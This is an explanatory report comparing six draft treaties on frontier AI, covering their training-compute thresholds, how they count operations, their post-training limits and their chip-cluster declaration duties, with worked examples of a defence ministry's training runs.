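# Compute thresholds as the scope of draft treaties on frontier AI, and how the drafts treat military and government training

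## The drafts, and why they define their reach by computing power

Frontier AI commonly refers to the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. Since 2023, several groups of researchers and campaigners have written draft treaties, or plans for treaties, that would place the development of such models under international control. The drafts differ over who would govern, how long the restrictions would last, and whether the aim is to stop development or only to be able to stop it. But they all separate permitted from restricted development by the amount of computing power used to train a model, and some also limit the number of chips in one place. None of them is in force.

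### What a treaty's scope settles

The scope of a treaty is the set of activities it covers, who carries them out, and where. A ban on training large AI models might bind a government's own laboratories, the companies on its soil, or both. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) covers both. Each Party, meaning each state bound by the agreement, promises not to conduct training above a stated limit and not to permit any entity within its jurisdiction to do so. The four authors belong to the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley. Their text, referred to here as the MIRI agreement, is the most recent of the six drafts compared in this report.

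Arms control treaties can define a forbidden activity by purpose or by quantity. The Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons bans laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, while the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. Scher and colleagues cite both as precedents but follow the test ban for AI training. They argue that a numerical limit avoids disputes over what words mean. A rule about purpose would also miss accidents. The laser protocol does not stop anyone from making a blinding weapon by mistake, and nobody knows at what point AI development would become irreversible, so a developer might pass that point unintentionally.

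A limit on computing power applies according to how much a developer uses, regardless of who the developer is or what the model is for. If a hospital, a start-up and a defence ministry run the same computation, the limit applies to all of them or none. To treat one of them differently, the drafter has to write a carve-out, an exception that lets a named activity exceed the limit or skip a duty.

### Superintelligence, training compute and AI chips

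Most of these drafters want to prevent artificial superintelligence, which Scher and colleagues describe in their introduction as AI "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks". The articles of their agreement instead define it as any AI whose cognitive performance is so far above the human level that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors cannot apply that test before such an AI exists, and once one exists the test would come too late. The agreement therefore presumes that anyone who develops AI beyond its limits without authorisation is aiming at superintelligence, whatever their actual intention. The limits thus determine what is prohibited, and the definition mostly explains why they are there.

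A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts them until the model does something useful. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, which is a three followed by 24 zeros. The similar term "FLOP per second" measures the speed of a chip.

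The total computation in a training run is the number of chips, times their rated speed, times the fraction of that speed they achieve, times how long they run. Scher and colleagues give an example using the H100, a chip made by the American company NVIDIA. Sixteen H100s, running low-precision arithmetic at half their rated speed, perform 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days. Training DeepSeek-V3 took 300 times as much computation. On the same assumptions, those 16 chips would need six years to match it, while 1,600 of them would need about three weeks.

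Drafters must decide which operations count. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, report disagreement about whether to count only a model's initial training (pre-training) or also its later training (post-training) and even the computing used to run it (inference). The MIRI agreement defines a training run as any process that optimises the parameters, but leaves out inference. It counts operations by whichever of two methods gives the higher total, so a developer can't lower the figure by switching to less precise arithmetic.

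AI chips are processors designed mainly for this kind of work. The best known are graphics processors (GPUs) such as the H100. Scher and colleagues concede that no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips, and their definition includes hardware that could effectively be repurposed. They therefore rely on the combined speed of a group of chips and give little weight to what the manufacturer calls them.

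### Why compute, of all things

Scher and colleagues write that they would prefer to limit training by what the finished system can do, but that no one can confidently predict this before the system exists. The same problem comes up early in the Future of Life Institute's *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI* (2024), an interview with a co-author of two of the other texts. The campaign group PauseAI did propose a capability threshold, covering models with capabilities "expected to exceed GPT-4". Scholefield and colleagues note that the group admits capabilities are hard to predict and such a threshold may be hard to enforce.

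Testing the finished model, the obvious alternative to a compute threshold, has two weaknesses. First, the science of evaluation is immature. Scholefield and colleagues cite the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, as saying that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. Second, testing happens only after the model exists. Scher and colleagues argue that if a model exists that could do catastrophic harm merely by running, governments have to control its use as well as its training, which requires far more intrusive measures.

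Training compute can be known earlier, because a developer has to plan the chips and hours before a large run begins. It can give an inspector an estimate in advance, and the MIRI agreement requires one for the runs it monitors. Compute is also a rough guide to ability, since models trained with more of it tend to be more capable, a pattern that researchers call scaling laws. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, whose work Scholefield and colleagues draw on, therefore treat a compute threshold as an "initial filter" for picking out models that may pose a high risk and deserve a closer look. This use is more modest than measuring danger and easier to defend. A draft that bans training outright above its threshold relies on compute for more than filtering.

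MIRI's *Summary*, a shorter account of the agreement from May 2026, gives another reason to define the drafts' reach by computing power: software is hard to monitor, but the chips that train frontier models pass through a few bottlenecks. NVIDIA designs most of the chips, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates them, and the machines TSMC needs come only from the Dutch company ASML. Frontier training takes thousands of chips, and 16 H100s alone cost around $500,000 in 2025. An authority that can find the chips therefore has some hope of finding the training.

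The alternatives to compute are harder to measure or monitor, according to Scholefield and colleagues. The number of parameters rises and falls with training compute but is harder to monitor. Training data has no objective or standardised measure of quantity and quality, and a model's architecture is hard to quantify. Compute thresholds also had precedents by the time most of the drafts appeared, in the EU's AI Act, the Biden administration's 2023 executive order and a Californian bill that the governor vetoed.

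Critics are right, however, that compute may stop tracking risk. Sara Hooker, whose objections Scholefield and colleagues summarise, stresses that scaling laws are empirical observations, not laws of nature. The relationship is already shifting, as Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. A fixed limit would therefore let through more capable models every year. Drafters recognise this, and proposals of this kind commonly provide for revising the number. The case for compute is that nothing else that matters can be measured in advance, and it holds for as long as powerful models need a great deal of hardware.

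### Six texts from 2023 to 2025

The earliest draft is the Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation, which Scholefield and colleagues attribute to Tolga Bilge. It would limit training and create a Joint AI Safety Laboratory, an international institution that would develop the larger models and research how to make them safe. It would forbid all development above a higher limit. A 2023 open letter, *Urging an International AI Treaty*, similarly called for compute thresholds that would fall over time, a shared safety laboratory modelled on the physics centre CERN, and a commission to monitor compliance.

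In November 2023 Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil published a Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence (the Miotti draft). A forum post by one of the drafters, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, reproduces the text, which is written as a full treaty, with a preamble and numbered articles. The treaty's main provision bans developing AI systems above an agreed amount of compute. The draft also includes emergency response plans, protection for whistleblowers and a commitment to avoid an arms race, but it leaves the agency that would enforce the ban to further negotiation.

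Miotti and Bilge then worked together, writing *A Narrow Path* with Dave Kasten and James Newport. Miotti and colleagues announced the plan, which comes from the campaign organisation ControlAI, on 7 October 2024. It has three phases, and its conditions and policies cover much more than a single treaty. The four writers asked what response to the risk of extinction would solve the problem for at least 20 years. The plan begins with a moratorium of that length on the most powerful models, to allow time to build institutions and learn how to make advanced AI safely.

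The conditional treaty proposed in March 2025 is milder. Development above a compute threshold would continue under audits of the models and of the developer's information security and governance. A network of national AI safety institutes could pause development if they judged the risks unacceptable. Rebecca Scholefield and Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, a research and campaign group, wrote the paper with Samuel Martin, who is independent. The group had first suggested the idea in a 2024 opinion piece for TIME, according to its *New AI safety treaty paper out*. The paper by Scholefield and colleagues reviews other people's proposals and ends with recommendations rather than articles that a state could sign.

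In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. The book's website includes *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* (the book draft), which provides a commentary and a discussion of precedents for each article. The drafters say that they are not policymakers, that they are not well versed in international law, and that their numbers are guesses. They expect that governments would in practice spread the provisions over several treaties.

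The MIRI agreement, also written as annotated articles, followed in November 2025 with an introductory paper that argues for it. Its halt would last until AI development can proceed safely, which MIRI's announcement of the report says "could mean decades". The authors' possible conditions for lifting the halt include a research field with a years-long record of solving problems in alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

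| Text | Authors | Date | Form | Main aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty on AI Safety and Cooperation | Bilge | 2023 | Draft treaty | Ban above an upper limit, with a joint laboratory |
| Miotti draft | Miotti and Wasil | November 2023 | Treaty articles | Ban above a global cap |
| *A Narrow Path* | Miotti, Bilge, Kasten and Newport | October 2024 | Policy plan | Temporary halt |
| Conditional treaty | Scholefield and colleagues | March 2025 | Review with recommendations | Conditional pause |
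| Book draft | Yudkowsky and Soares | 2025 | Annotated treaty articles | Ban "under present conditions" |
| MIRI agreement | Scher and colleagues | November 2025 | Annotated treaty articles | Halt until development is safe |

### How the texts descend, and which version to read

Several of the six drafts are related, so their shared use of compute does not reflect six independent choices. The Miotti draft credits Bilge's treaty, and the two men later wrote *A Narrow Path* together. The two MIRI texts are closer still. The preamble of the MIRI agreement matches that of the book draft almost word for word, with "Agreement" in place of "Treaty". Most of the definitions are also the same, including the one of superintelligence and the presumption attached to it. The later text clearly reworks the earlier one, judging by this shared wording rather than any statement from the authors.

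The book draft creates an International Superintelligence Agency in which every Party has a vote, but the MIRI agreement, which reworks that draft, puts the United States and China in charge. The book's drafters advise against starting with smaller steps because they think the situation is already out of control. Scher and colleagues instead add an appendix on reaching the full agreement in stages, beginning with confidence-building and transparency.

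There was at least one version in between, a treaty proposal that Aaron Scher presented in a talk for the research organisation FAR.AI, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, shortly before the book came out. This is probably the "earlier version" that MIRI's announcement mentions.

MIRI has since reissued the agreement twice in shorter form. The *Summary* of May 2026 keeps the same limits on training and chips but shifts the emphasis to a bilateral agreement, whose governing council might "perhaps ultimately" consist of only the United States and China. On 15 July 2026, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) republished the paper under its original title in the proceedings of IASEAI, a conference on safe and ethical AI. That version is 16 pages long, while the full report has more than fifty, and the *Summary* states that it omits much of the detail. The November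 2025 report is therefore the best source for the exact wording of a clause.

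## Training-compute thresholds and what each one triggers

Three of the six texts (the Miotti draft, the book draft and the MIRI agreement) set their ban at 10^24 FLOP. But the Miotti draft forbids much more above that threshold than the two MIRI texts do, and it uses a different rule to count operations.

### What each draft requires

The Miotti draft has the strictest top tier. Under the articles reproduced in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, each state must prohibit the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of AI systems above the Moratorium Threshold of 10^24 FLOP. None of the substantive articles exempts existing models, so a state that ratified the treaty would have to withdraw models already in use. According to Scher and colleagues, 50 to 100 models exceeded that threshold by mid-2025.

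The same draft also sets a Danger Threshold of 10^21 FLOP, which triggers regulation. Anyone who develops or uses a system between this threshold and the higher one for the ban has to show that they follow appropriate safeguards, such as information security requirements, probabilistic risk assessments and outside audits. Each state imposes these rules within its own borders. One H100 running low-precision arithmetic at half its rated speed would pass 10^21 FLOP in 12 days, so the rules would reach plenty of university groups. The review by Scholefield and colleagues lists 10^21 as Miotti and Wasil's threshold, which is right for regulation but could mislead readers looking for the ban. The draft also prohibits human-level AI and superintelligence at any amount of compute.

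The treaty published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (the book draft) and the MIRI agreement both ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training runs above 10^23, and both leave runs below 10^22 free of oversight. For runs in between, the book draft requires a state to report the run to the International Superintelligence Agency before it starts. The run counts as approved if the agency does not respond within 30 days, unless the agency has given notice that it needs longer. Under the MIRI agreement, the run cannot begin until American and Chinese inspectors at the site approve it in writing.

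Neither text bans existing models. Scher and colleagues restrict new training but not the use of current models, because they want people to keep access to them.

In both MIRI texts, the international body can order a pause even after approving a run, if monitoring reveals worrying capabilities or behaviour. A state that discovers a run above the thresholds must report and halt it, and the run may resume only with the body's approval. The Miotti draft calls for emergency plans, and states would have to show that they can stop a run before, or immediately after, it crosses the Moratorium Threshold.

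Scholefield and colleagues give two thresholds for Bilge's treaty. Only the joint laboratory could develop a model above 10^23 FLOP, and nobody could develop one above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. A national government could therefore use at most a tenth of the compute that the other three texts allow, while the joint laboratory could use up to 25 times as much as those texts allow anyone.

The conditional treaty does not specify a compute threshold. Scholefield and colleagues describe finding the right level as a research priority, and would have national AI safety institutes set the threshold for audits, revise it and decide how to calculate it, possibly in combination with other measures. Until the institutes choose a figure, it is impossible to tell which models the treaty would cover.

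A separate policy brief from ControlAI, the publisher of *A Narrow Path*, proposes a regulator that issues licences in three tiers. A developer would need a training licence for any model above 10^25 FLOP, and would have to present detailed plans for mitigating its risks. This threshold is for licensing and does not show where the 20-year moratorium in *A Narrow Path* would begin.

Two other proposals in the same review fall within this range. Robert Trager and colleagues suggest 10^24 FLOP in a scheme that would require firms to get a licence for large training runs, and PauseAI proposes 10^25. Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues set no numerical threshold. They would reserve models above a "tolerable" level of risk for an international laboratory and prohibit those above an "unacceptable" level, so someone would have to decide what those terms mean in each case.

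### Thresholds in law and the size of real models

Domestic laws set higher thresholds. The EU's AI Act treats a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as a systemic risk, according to *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, a post by the law firm Fenwick that cites Article 51. California's SB 53 sets its frontier-model threshold at 10^26 FLOP, including fine-tuning, according to a reader's comment on MIRI's post explaining the thresholds it chose. Scholefield and colleagues give the same figure for the Biden administration's executive order and for SB 1047, the vetoed California bill.

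These laws also require less of developers. Training a model above the EU or Californian threshold brings extra duties, but neither law prohibits it.

| Text | Threshold (FLOP) | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti draft | 10^21 | National regulation and safeguards |
| Miotti draft | 10^24 | Ban on development, possession and use |
| Bilge's treaty | 10^23 | Only the joint laboratory may develop |
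| Bilge's treaty | 2.5 × 10^25 | Nobody may develop |
| Book draft | 10^22 | Advance report; 30 days' silence normally counts as approval |
| MIRI agreement | 10^22 | Advance report and written approval |
| Both MIRI texts | 10^23 | Ban on post-training |
| Both MIRI texts | 10^24 | Ban on training |
| Conditional treaty | Left to the institutes | Audits and a possible pause |
| ControlAI brief | 10^25 | Training licence |
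| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Systemic-risk status |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Frontier-model status |

Scher and colleagues estimate that training took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, a relative of DeepSeek-V3, and about 5 × 10^24 for gpt-oss-120B, a model that OpenAI released for anyone to download. Like DeepSeek-V3, both exceed the treaty limit of 10^24 but fall below the EU's threshold of 10^25. OpenAI has not published a figure for GPT-4, released in 2023, but a common outside estimate is 2 × 10^25, which is 20 times the treaty limit and twice the EU's threshold. The largest runs by late 2025 took around 5 × 10^26, or 500 times the treaty limit. MIRI estimates that a run exactly at the limit would cost around a million dollars, which a large company or a government could easily afford.

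### How the drafts count operations

Developers train frontier models largely with numbers stored in 16 or 8 bits, because chips perform more operations per second on these than on 32-bit numbers. The Miotti draft, however, defines FLOP as "single-precision (32-bit) floating point operations" and gives no rule for converting operations in other formats.

Whether a run of 3 × 10^24 operations on 8-bit numbers is legal depends on how the cap's term "32-bit" is read. If the cap covers only operations that the chips perform in 32 bits, the run counts as almost zero operations and is legal. If operations are converted by bit length, so that four 8-bit operations equal one 32-bit operation, the run comes to 7.5 × 10^23, which requires safeguards but is not banned. If "32-bit" is only a loose way of saying "operation", the run is three times the limit. The drafters can hardly have meant to exempt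 the models they were worried about, but a government that wanted the exemption could argue that the definition allows it.

The two MIRI texts close this gap by counting a run as either its plain number of operations, in whatever format the developer used, or its 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. They give no conversion formula, but their measure of chip capacity scales with bit length, and the same scaling works here. On that basis, 10^24 8-bit operations are equivalent to 5 × 10^23 16-bit operations, so the run counts as the higher plain total of 10^24. The same number of 32-bit operations counts as 2 × 10^24, which could disadvantage the occasional project that needs high precision.

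Drafters also have to decide which computation counts toward a model's total. In the MIRI texts, a training run includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and large searches for good training settings, if these update the parameters. Inference does not seem to count, even if a developer trains a new model on the output.

Anthony Aguirre's 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human* counts data preparation, training, fine-tuning and any other computation that could have affected the network as training compute. If another AI model generated the data, the rule also counts that model's computation, tracing back until it reaches input that a human significantly changed. This rule is much harder to evade than the MIRI rule, but also much harder to apply. An inspector would have to reconstruct the history of every dataset, whereas the MIRI rule requires only a record of what the chips did during training.

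The MIRI texts also have a gap, because their articles on definitions and training contain no rule for adding up successive runs on one model. A developer with 3 × 10^23 FLOP of post-training to do could split it into four equal runs, each below the ban at 10^23. Each run would still exceed 10^22, so the developer would have to report all four and the authorities could refuse them. But if the developer split the work into 31 equal runs, none would have to be reported. An inspector would presumably treat an obvious series as a single "computational process", the term used in the definition, but a real treaty should add a sentence to settle this rather than leave it to the inspector.

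### A defence ministry trains a new model

A developer can estimate training compute before a run as about 6 × parameters × training tokens, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make its prediction. Working out how each parameter should change takes about four more.

For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, the rule counts only the active ones. DeepSeek-V3 uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters per token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The rule gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, close to the 3 × 10^24 that Scher and colleagues use.

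Now suppose that a defence ministry wants a model to summarise intelligence reports. It trains one with 20 billion parameters, all of them active, on 2 trillion tokens:

6 × (20 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) = 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP

At MIRI's price this costs about $240,000. The drafts would treat the run very differently.

The Miotti draft would allow the ministry's training run, subject to national regulation. The ministry would have to show its country's regulators that it had the required safeguards in place. The ambiguity over 32-bit operations hardly matters here. If the ministry used 8-bit numbers, converting the operations by bit length would still give 6 × 10^22 FLOP, 60 times the Danger Threshold. The run would fall below the threshold only on the most literal reading, in which 8-bit operations do not count at all.

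Under the book draft, the ministry's government would report the run in advance, hand over the training code and an estimate of the compute, and give the agency's staff supervised access to the data. It would then wait until it received an answer or the 30 days ended. The MIRI agreement requires the report to include the training data. It also limits the ministry to techniques on an approved list and requires it to wait until the inspectors sign.

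Bilge's treaty would forbid the run, going by the figures in Scholefield and colleagues' review. The run exceeds the treaty's 10^23 threshold by a factor of 2.4, so the joint laboratory would be the one to develop the model.

The outcome under the conditional treaty depends on a threshold that has not been set yet. If the institutes copied the EU's threshold, the ministry's run would use about one-fortieth of that compute, and the ministry would have no obligations. If they chose 10^23, the model would need the full set of audits, since Scholefield and colleagues would "ideally" apply the treaty to military models as well as civilian ones. ControlAI's brief would not require a training licence for a run this size. The run is also far below the European and Californian thresholds, whether or not those laws bind a defence ministry.

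### The ministry adapts an older model

Suppose instead that the ministry takes a model trained before the treaty entered into force and spends 3 × 10^23 FLOP adapting it to its own documents. Both MIRI texts forbid this, because they class any further training of such a model as post-training, which is banned from 10^23 FLOP. Training a new model with the same amount of compute would require approval but would not be banned.

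Scher and colleagues justify the harsher treatment by noting that many older models took more than 10^24 FLOP to train, and that developers have put the parameters of many of them online. Governments cannot realistically stop people from using those copies, but they can stop anyone from making large modifications, which is the purpose of the lower threshold.

However, the rule makes no exception for small older models. If the ministry had finished its own 20-billion-parameter model a month before the treaty took effect, adapting it with 3 × 10^23 FLOP would also be illegal. The two runs together would use 5.4 × 10^23 FLOP, about half of what the texts permit for a new model. The ministry would be better off discarding the old model and training a new one with approval, which looks like an unintended result of the drafting.

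The definition is also broader than its stated purpose. It covers any training run after a model's pre-training, so the 10^23 FLOP limit, as written, applies to new models too, although according to the notes to the MIRI agreement it is meant for old ones. A developer who trained a new model with 5 × 10^23 FLOP and then used 2 × 10^23 for reinforcement learning would violate the agreement's wording but not its stated purpose. The international body could authorise an exception for an activity it considers safe, but a developer should be able to tell what the limit is without relying on one.

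Under the Miotti draft, what applies to the ministry depends on which model it starts from. The draft has no separate threshold for post-training and counts the compute "required to develop" a system, which most naturally includes the original training. If the original training took less than 7 × 10^23 FLOP, the adapted model stays below 10^24 FLOP and the ministry only has to satisfy its national regulators. If the ministry starts from DeepSeek-V3, it is in breach before any training, because the treaty does not let anyone possess that model.

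The conditional treaty again leaves the matter to the institutes, which would decide whether post-training counts at all.

### Why MIRI set its limits so low

Nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a superintelligence, or an AI that could do AI research by itself. MIRI admits this in the post on its thresholds and argues that scaling laws cannot provide the answer. Those laws relate training compute to a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Nobody can tell from a forecast of the loss whether the model could design a weapon. The laws also assume that algorithms and data quality stay fixed, and both were improving quickly when MIRI wrote the post.

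MIRI therefore calls its limits a gamble. It is betting that 10^24 FLOP is not enough to build superintelligence with the algorithms and data that exist when the agreement starts. It is also betting that 10^22 FLOP, the most anyone could use without monitoring, will not be enough even if somebody illicitly improves the algorithms afterwards. Above 10^22 FLOP, inspectors would check that developers use only older, approved techniques.

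MIRI's caution comes partly from AI companies' reports. Some had begun to say they could not rule out that their models would give novices substantial help with biological or chemical weapons, and OpenAI was planning for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. MIRI also imagines a delay of one to two years before such an agreement takes effect. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, a training run of 10^24 FLOP would by then achieve what took 3 to 9 × 10^24 FLOP when MIRI wrote. MIRI suspects the compute needed is now falling faster than that.

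The lower limit of 10^22 FLOP has a more practical basis. Hobbyists are unlikely to cross it by accident, and Scher and colleagues note that models of that size have so far seemed harmless. Higher limits would have been easier to monitor, because 100,000 chips working on a run of 10^26 FLOP are much more noticeable than 1,000 chips working on one of 10^24, but MIRI gave this little weight.

People who want a halt for other reasons might choose a different threshold. MIRI gives the example of someone worried mainly about lost jobs, who would want no new model to surpass the existing ones. MIRI itself aims only to prevent the training of superintelligence or anything else unacceptably dangerous. It hopes the point where training becomes that dangerous lies above the current frontier, but it does not know how far above, so it would keep new training below the frontier as a precaution.

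One reader of the post warned that policymakers may dismiss a limit ten times lower than the EU's figure and a hundred times lower than California's. The reader suspected that legislators had chosen those figures for political feasibility rather than from any analysis of safety, and MIRI agreed. That is a fair point, and the EU's threshold only marks where scrutiny begins, so it is no evidence that a run of 5 × 10^24 FLOP is safe. But policymakers may still dismiss MIRI's limit, because lawmakers usually attach light duties to low thresholds and bans to high ones, and MIRI would ban runs that fall below the EU's threshold for systemic risk. To defend that ban, MIRI has to persuade governments to act even though, by its own account, nobody can estimate how much compute makes training dangerous.

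Others argue that developers have trained models with hundreds of times more compute than the limit allows and no catastrophe has followed, so runs well below that scale should stay legal. MIRI accepted that the frontier models of the time were not yet dangerous in the sense that concerns it, but the limit has to hold for later algorithms too. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the lack of an accident so far is little evidence that the cliff is far away, and the right decision is to brake.

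Scher and colleagues add that arms control treaties have set limits below existing levels before. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made the United States and other naval powers scrap dozens of large warships. The comparison fits the Miotti draft better than their own MIRI agreement, because only the Miotti draft would make states give up what they already have. The MIRI agreement leaves the 50 to 100 models above its limit in use, so the limit is much less burdensome than it first appears. Users would lose the improvements they expect from future models, and developers could no longer heavily retrain current ones.

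Another reader suggested that the limits might be far too high because superintelligence might need only 10^20 FLOP, or about 27 hours on a single H100. No authority could realistically police computing on that scale, so the reader wanted a plan that does not depend on doing so. MIRI's agreement tries to keep the compute needed from falling that far by restricting research into more efficient algorithms, but inspectors cannot enforce that restriction by counting operations.

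## Chip counts as a second trigger

Inspectors can only count the operations in a training run if they know where the run is taking place, and the chips are harder to hide than the computation. According to Scher and colleagues, one H100 draws 700 watts, about as much as the average American home, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts for the chips alone. Sites of that size need large transmission lines, which are visible even in public satellite images. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) says inspectors could verify the amount of computing hardware, its location and its division between training and inference, either now or in the near future.

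The two MIRI texts, the Miotti draft and ControlAI's licensing brief therefore add duties that depend on how much hardware someone has. These apply whether or not the owner trains a model.

However, a hardware rule cannot replace the limit on training. *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, a ControlAI post by Leahy and Alfour, opposes a ban on new data centres in the United States because it does not directly address the risk and developers could still build dangerous AI. Tracking only new chips would have a similar weakness, since the danger comes from the total number of unmonitored chips and plenty already exist. The MIRI agreement covers both existing and new chips, and owners may keep using them for permitted work.

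### What makes a covered chip cluster

The hardware duties in the MIRI agreement apply to any covered chip cluster, a set of AI chips with a combined capacity of more than 16 H100-equivalents. To apply the definition, an inspector starts with the speed of each chip. One H100-equivalent is 990 trillion operations per second (990 TFLOP/s) on 16-bit numbers. The agreement also expresses this as Total Processing Performance (TPP), which allows comparison between chips that use different number formats:

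TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second) × (bit length)

The formula includes a factor of two because each step consists of two operations. An H100 performs 495 trillion steps per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 495 × 16 = 15,840. It performs twice as many steps per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP. A chip with half this TPP counts as half an H100. The formula leaves out memory, which also affects training, because Scher and colleagues consider speed more important.

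The inspector then adds up the chips. Sixteen H100s have a combined speed of 15,840 TFLOP/s and a combined TPP of 253,440. (The number 15,840 turns up twice only because the format has 16 bits and the limit is 16 chips.)

Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between separate machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they are networked to work on the same tasks. Internet connections outside data centres are slower than the bandwidth threshold, so people's computers do not become a cluster just by being online. But the rule about shared tasks has no minimum bandwidth, so it would cover enthusiasts who pool enough chips over slow connections to train a model together.

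The definition's examples include a single NVIDIA GB200 NVL72 rack, which has 72 AI chips, and three eight-chip H100 servers in the same building. Two such servers have exactly 16 chips and stay within the limit. But if two university departments in one building each own two servers, the building has 32 chips, and the definition seems to cover them all even if neither department knows about the other's servers. The text gives no distance for co-location, so it's unclear whether the chips would be counted together if the departments were in neighbouring buildings.

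### What the owner and the state must do

Once the agreement enters into force, each Party has 120 days to locate its clusters, bring them into declared facilities and submit a register of them to the Coalition Technical Body, the agreement's expert agency. The register gives the location, type and number of the chips, how they are connected, and their serial numbers where available. The Party must update it at least every 90 days. Monitoring then begins at the declared sites.

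Owners can keep their chips, and large data centres can usually stay where they are. Scher and colleagues expect clusters of fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents to move into larger facilities and their owners to use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Each cluster might have to be somewhere inspectors can reach within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights.

Other clauses deal with evasion. A Party may not split up a cluster to get below the limit or rotate chips between sites to defeat monitoring. Before moving AI chips, it must give 14 days' notice and wait for approval. Broken chips count as working ones until the technical body has arranged for their destruction to be certified, so an owner can't declare a few hundred to be scrap and repair them later.

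### How the chip limit supports the training limit

Scher and colleagues chose 16 H100s partly because of how long these would take to reach the training thresholds. They assume 8-bit arithmetic (FP8), at which an H100 is rated at 1,980 TFLOP/s, and 50% utilisation, meaning that the chips achieve half their rated speed:

16 × (1.98 × 10^15) × 0.5 = 1.584 × 10^16 FLOP per second

At that speed, 10^22 FLOP takes about 7.3 days and 10^24 FLOP takes about two years. The defence ministry's run of 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP from the previous section would take about 175 days.

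| Training run | FLOP | 16 H100s | 100 H100s | 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring begins | 10^22 | 7.3 days | 1.2 days | 2.8 hours |
| Ban on post-training | 10^23 | 73 days | 12 days | 1.2 days |
| The ministry's new model | 2.4 × 10^23 | 175 days | 28 days | 2.8 days |
| Ban on training | 10^24 | 2 years | 117 days | 12 days |

Scher and colleagues accept that someone could use undeclared chips to reach 10^22 FLOP, but they consider it somewhat impractical to continue to 10^24. That would take two years, which is a long time to train a single model, especially in secret.

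But the chip limit does much less to enforce the ban on post-training. Sixteen H100s, too few to require declaration, would reach 10^23 FLOP in 73 days, so a developer could take a powerful model that is freely available online and retrain it beyond the legal limit without declaring any chips. The ministry could likewise train its new model on undeclared chips in under six months. It would still have to report the run and get approval, but if it didn't, monitoring declared chips would not reveal the violation.

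A lower limit would help only a little. Scher and colleagues suggest that the technical body might have to reduce it to 8 H100-equivalents, which would double all the training times for the largest undeclared cluster. Post-training up to 10^23 FLOP would still take less than five months. The limit would have to be below two H100-equivalents for it to take two years.

The arithmetic also depends on today's algorithms. Scher and colleagues point out that if the compute needed for a given level of ability keeps falling threefold each year, the size of cluster that authorities have to monitor falls at the same rate. A 16-chip threshold would fall below a single H100 within three years, and ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those computers and think it would be wrong to try. A reader of *A Narrow Path* called this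 problem the plan's primary weakness, because regulating and monitoring large data centres does not easily stop algorithms from improving.

### Hardware provisions in the other drafts

The treaty published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has the same cluster definition, limit and deadlines as the MIRI agreement. Its International Superintelligence Agency would monitor clusters itself, whereas in the MIRI agreement the Parties do the monitoring and the technical body coordinates them. The book's draft is less strict about transfers, since the agency must have the chance to observe a move but does not have to approve it. A note to the draft says that its limit of 16 H100s is twice the one the book describes as clearly safe, which implies that the book's figure is 8. The drafters think 16 is probably still safe "for some time yet", and they leave later changes to the agency.

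The Miotti draft, as reproduced in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, commits each state to report the amount and location of "large concentrations of advanced hardware" to the relevant international authorities. The reporting procedure must allow verification at declared facilities and detection of secret ones. The draft defines no minimum number of chips for a large concentration, so a government could report only its ten biggest data centres and claim to have complied.

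Its definition of advanced hardware does not clarify the duty to report either. The term means powerful chips that "can be used to build" AI systems above the Danger Threshold of 10^21 FLOP, with no limit on how long this takes. A chip a tenth as fast as an H100 would need about four months. Given enough time, almost any modern graphics processor would qualify, unless the word "powerful" excludes it. The duty to report therefore depends on what "large" means, and each state would decide that for itself until the Parties agreed on a number.

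ControlAI gives a number in its licensing brief, but not for the moratorium in *A Narrow Path*. Cloud providers and data centres operating above 10^17 FLOP per second would need a compute licence, which would require them to track their hardware and check who their customers are. The threshold equals about 100 H100s, six times the MIRI limit, if the figure refers to 16-bit arithmetic, or about 50 H100s if it refers to 8-bit arithmetic.

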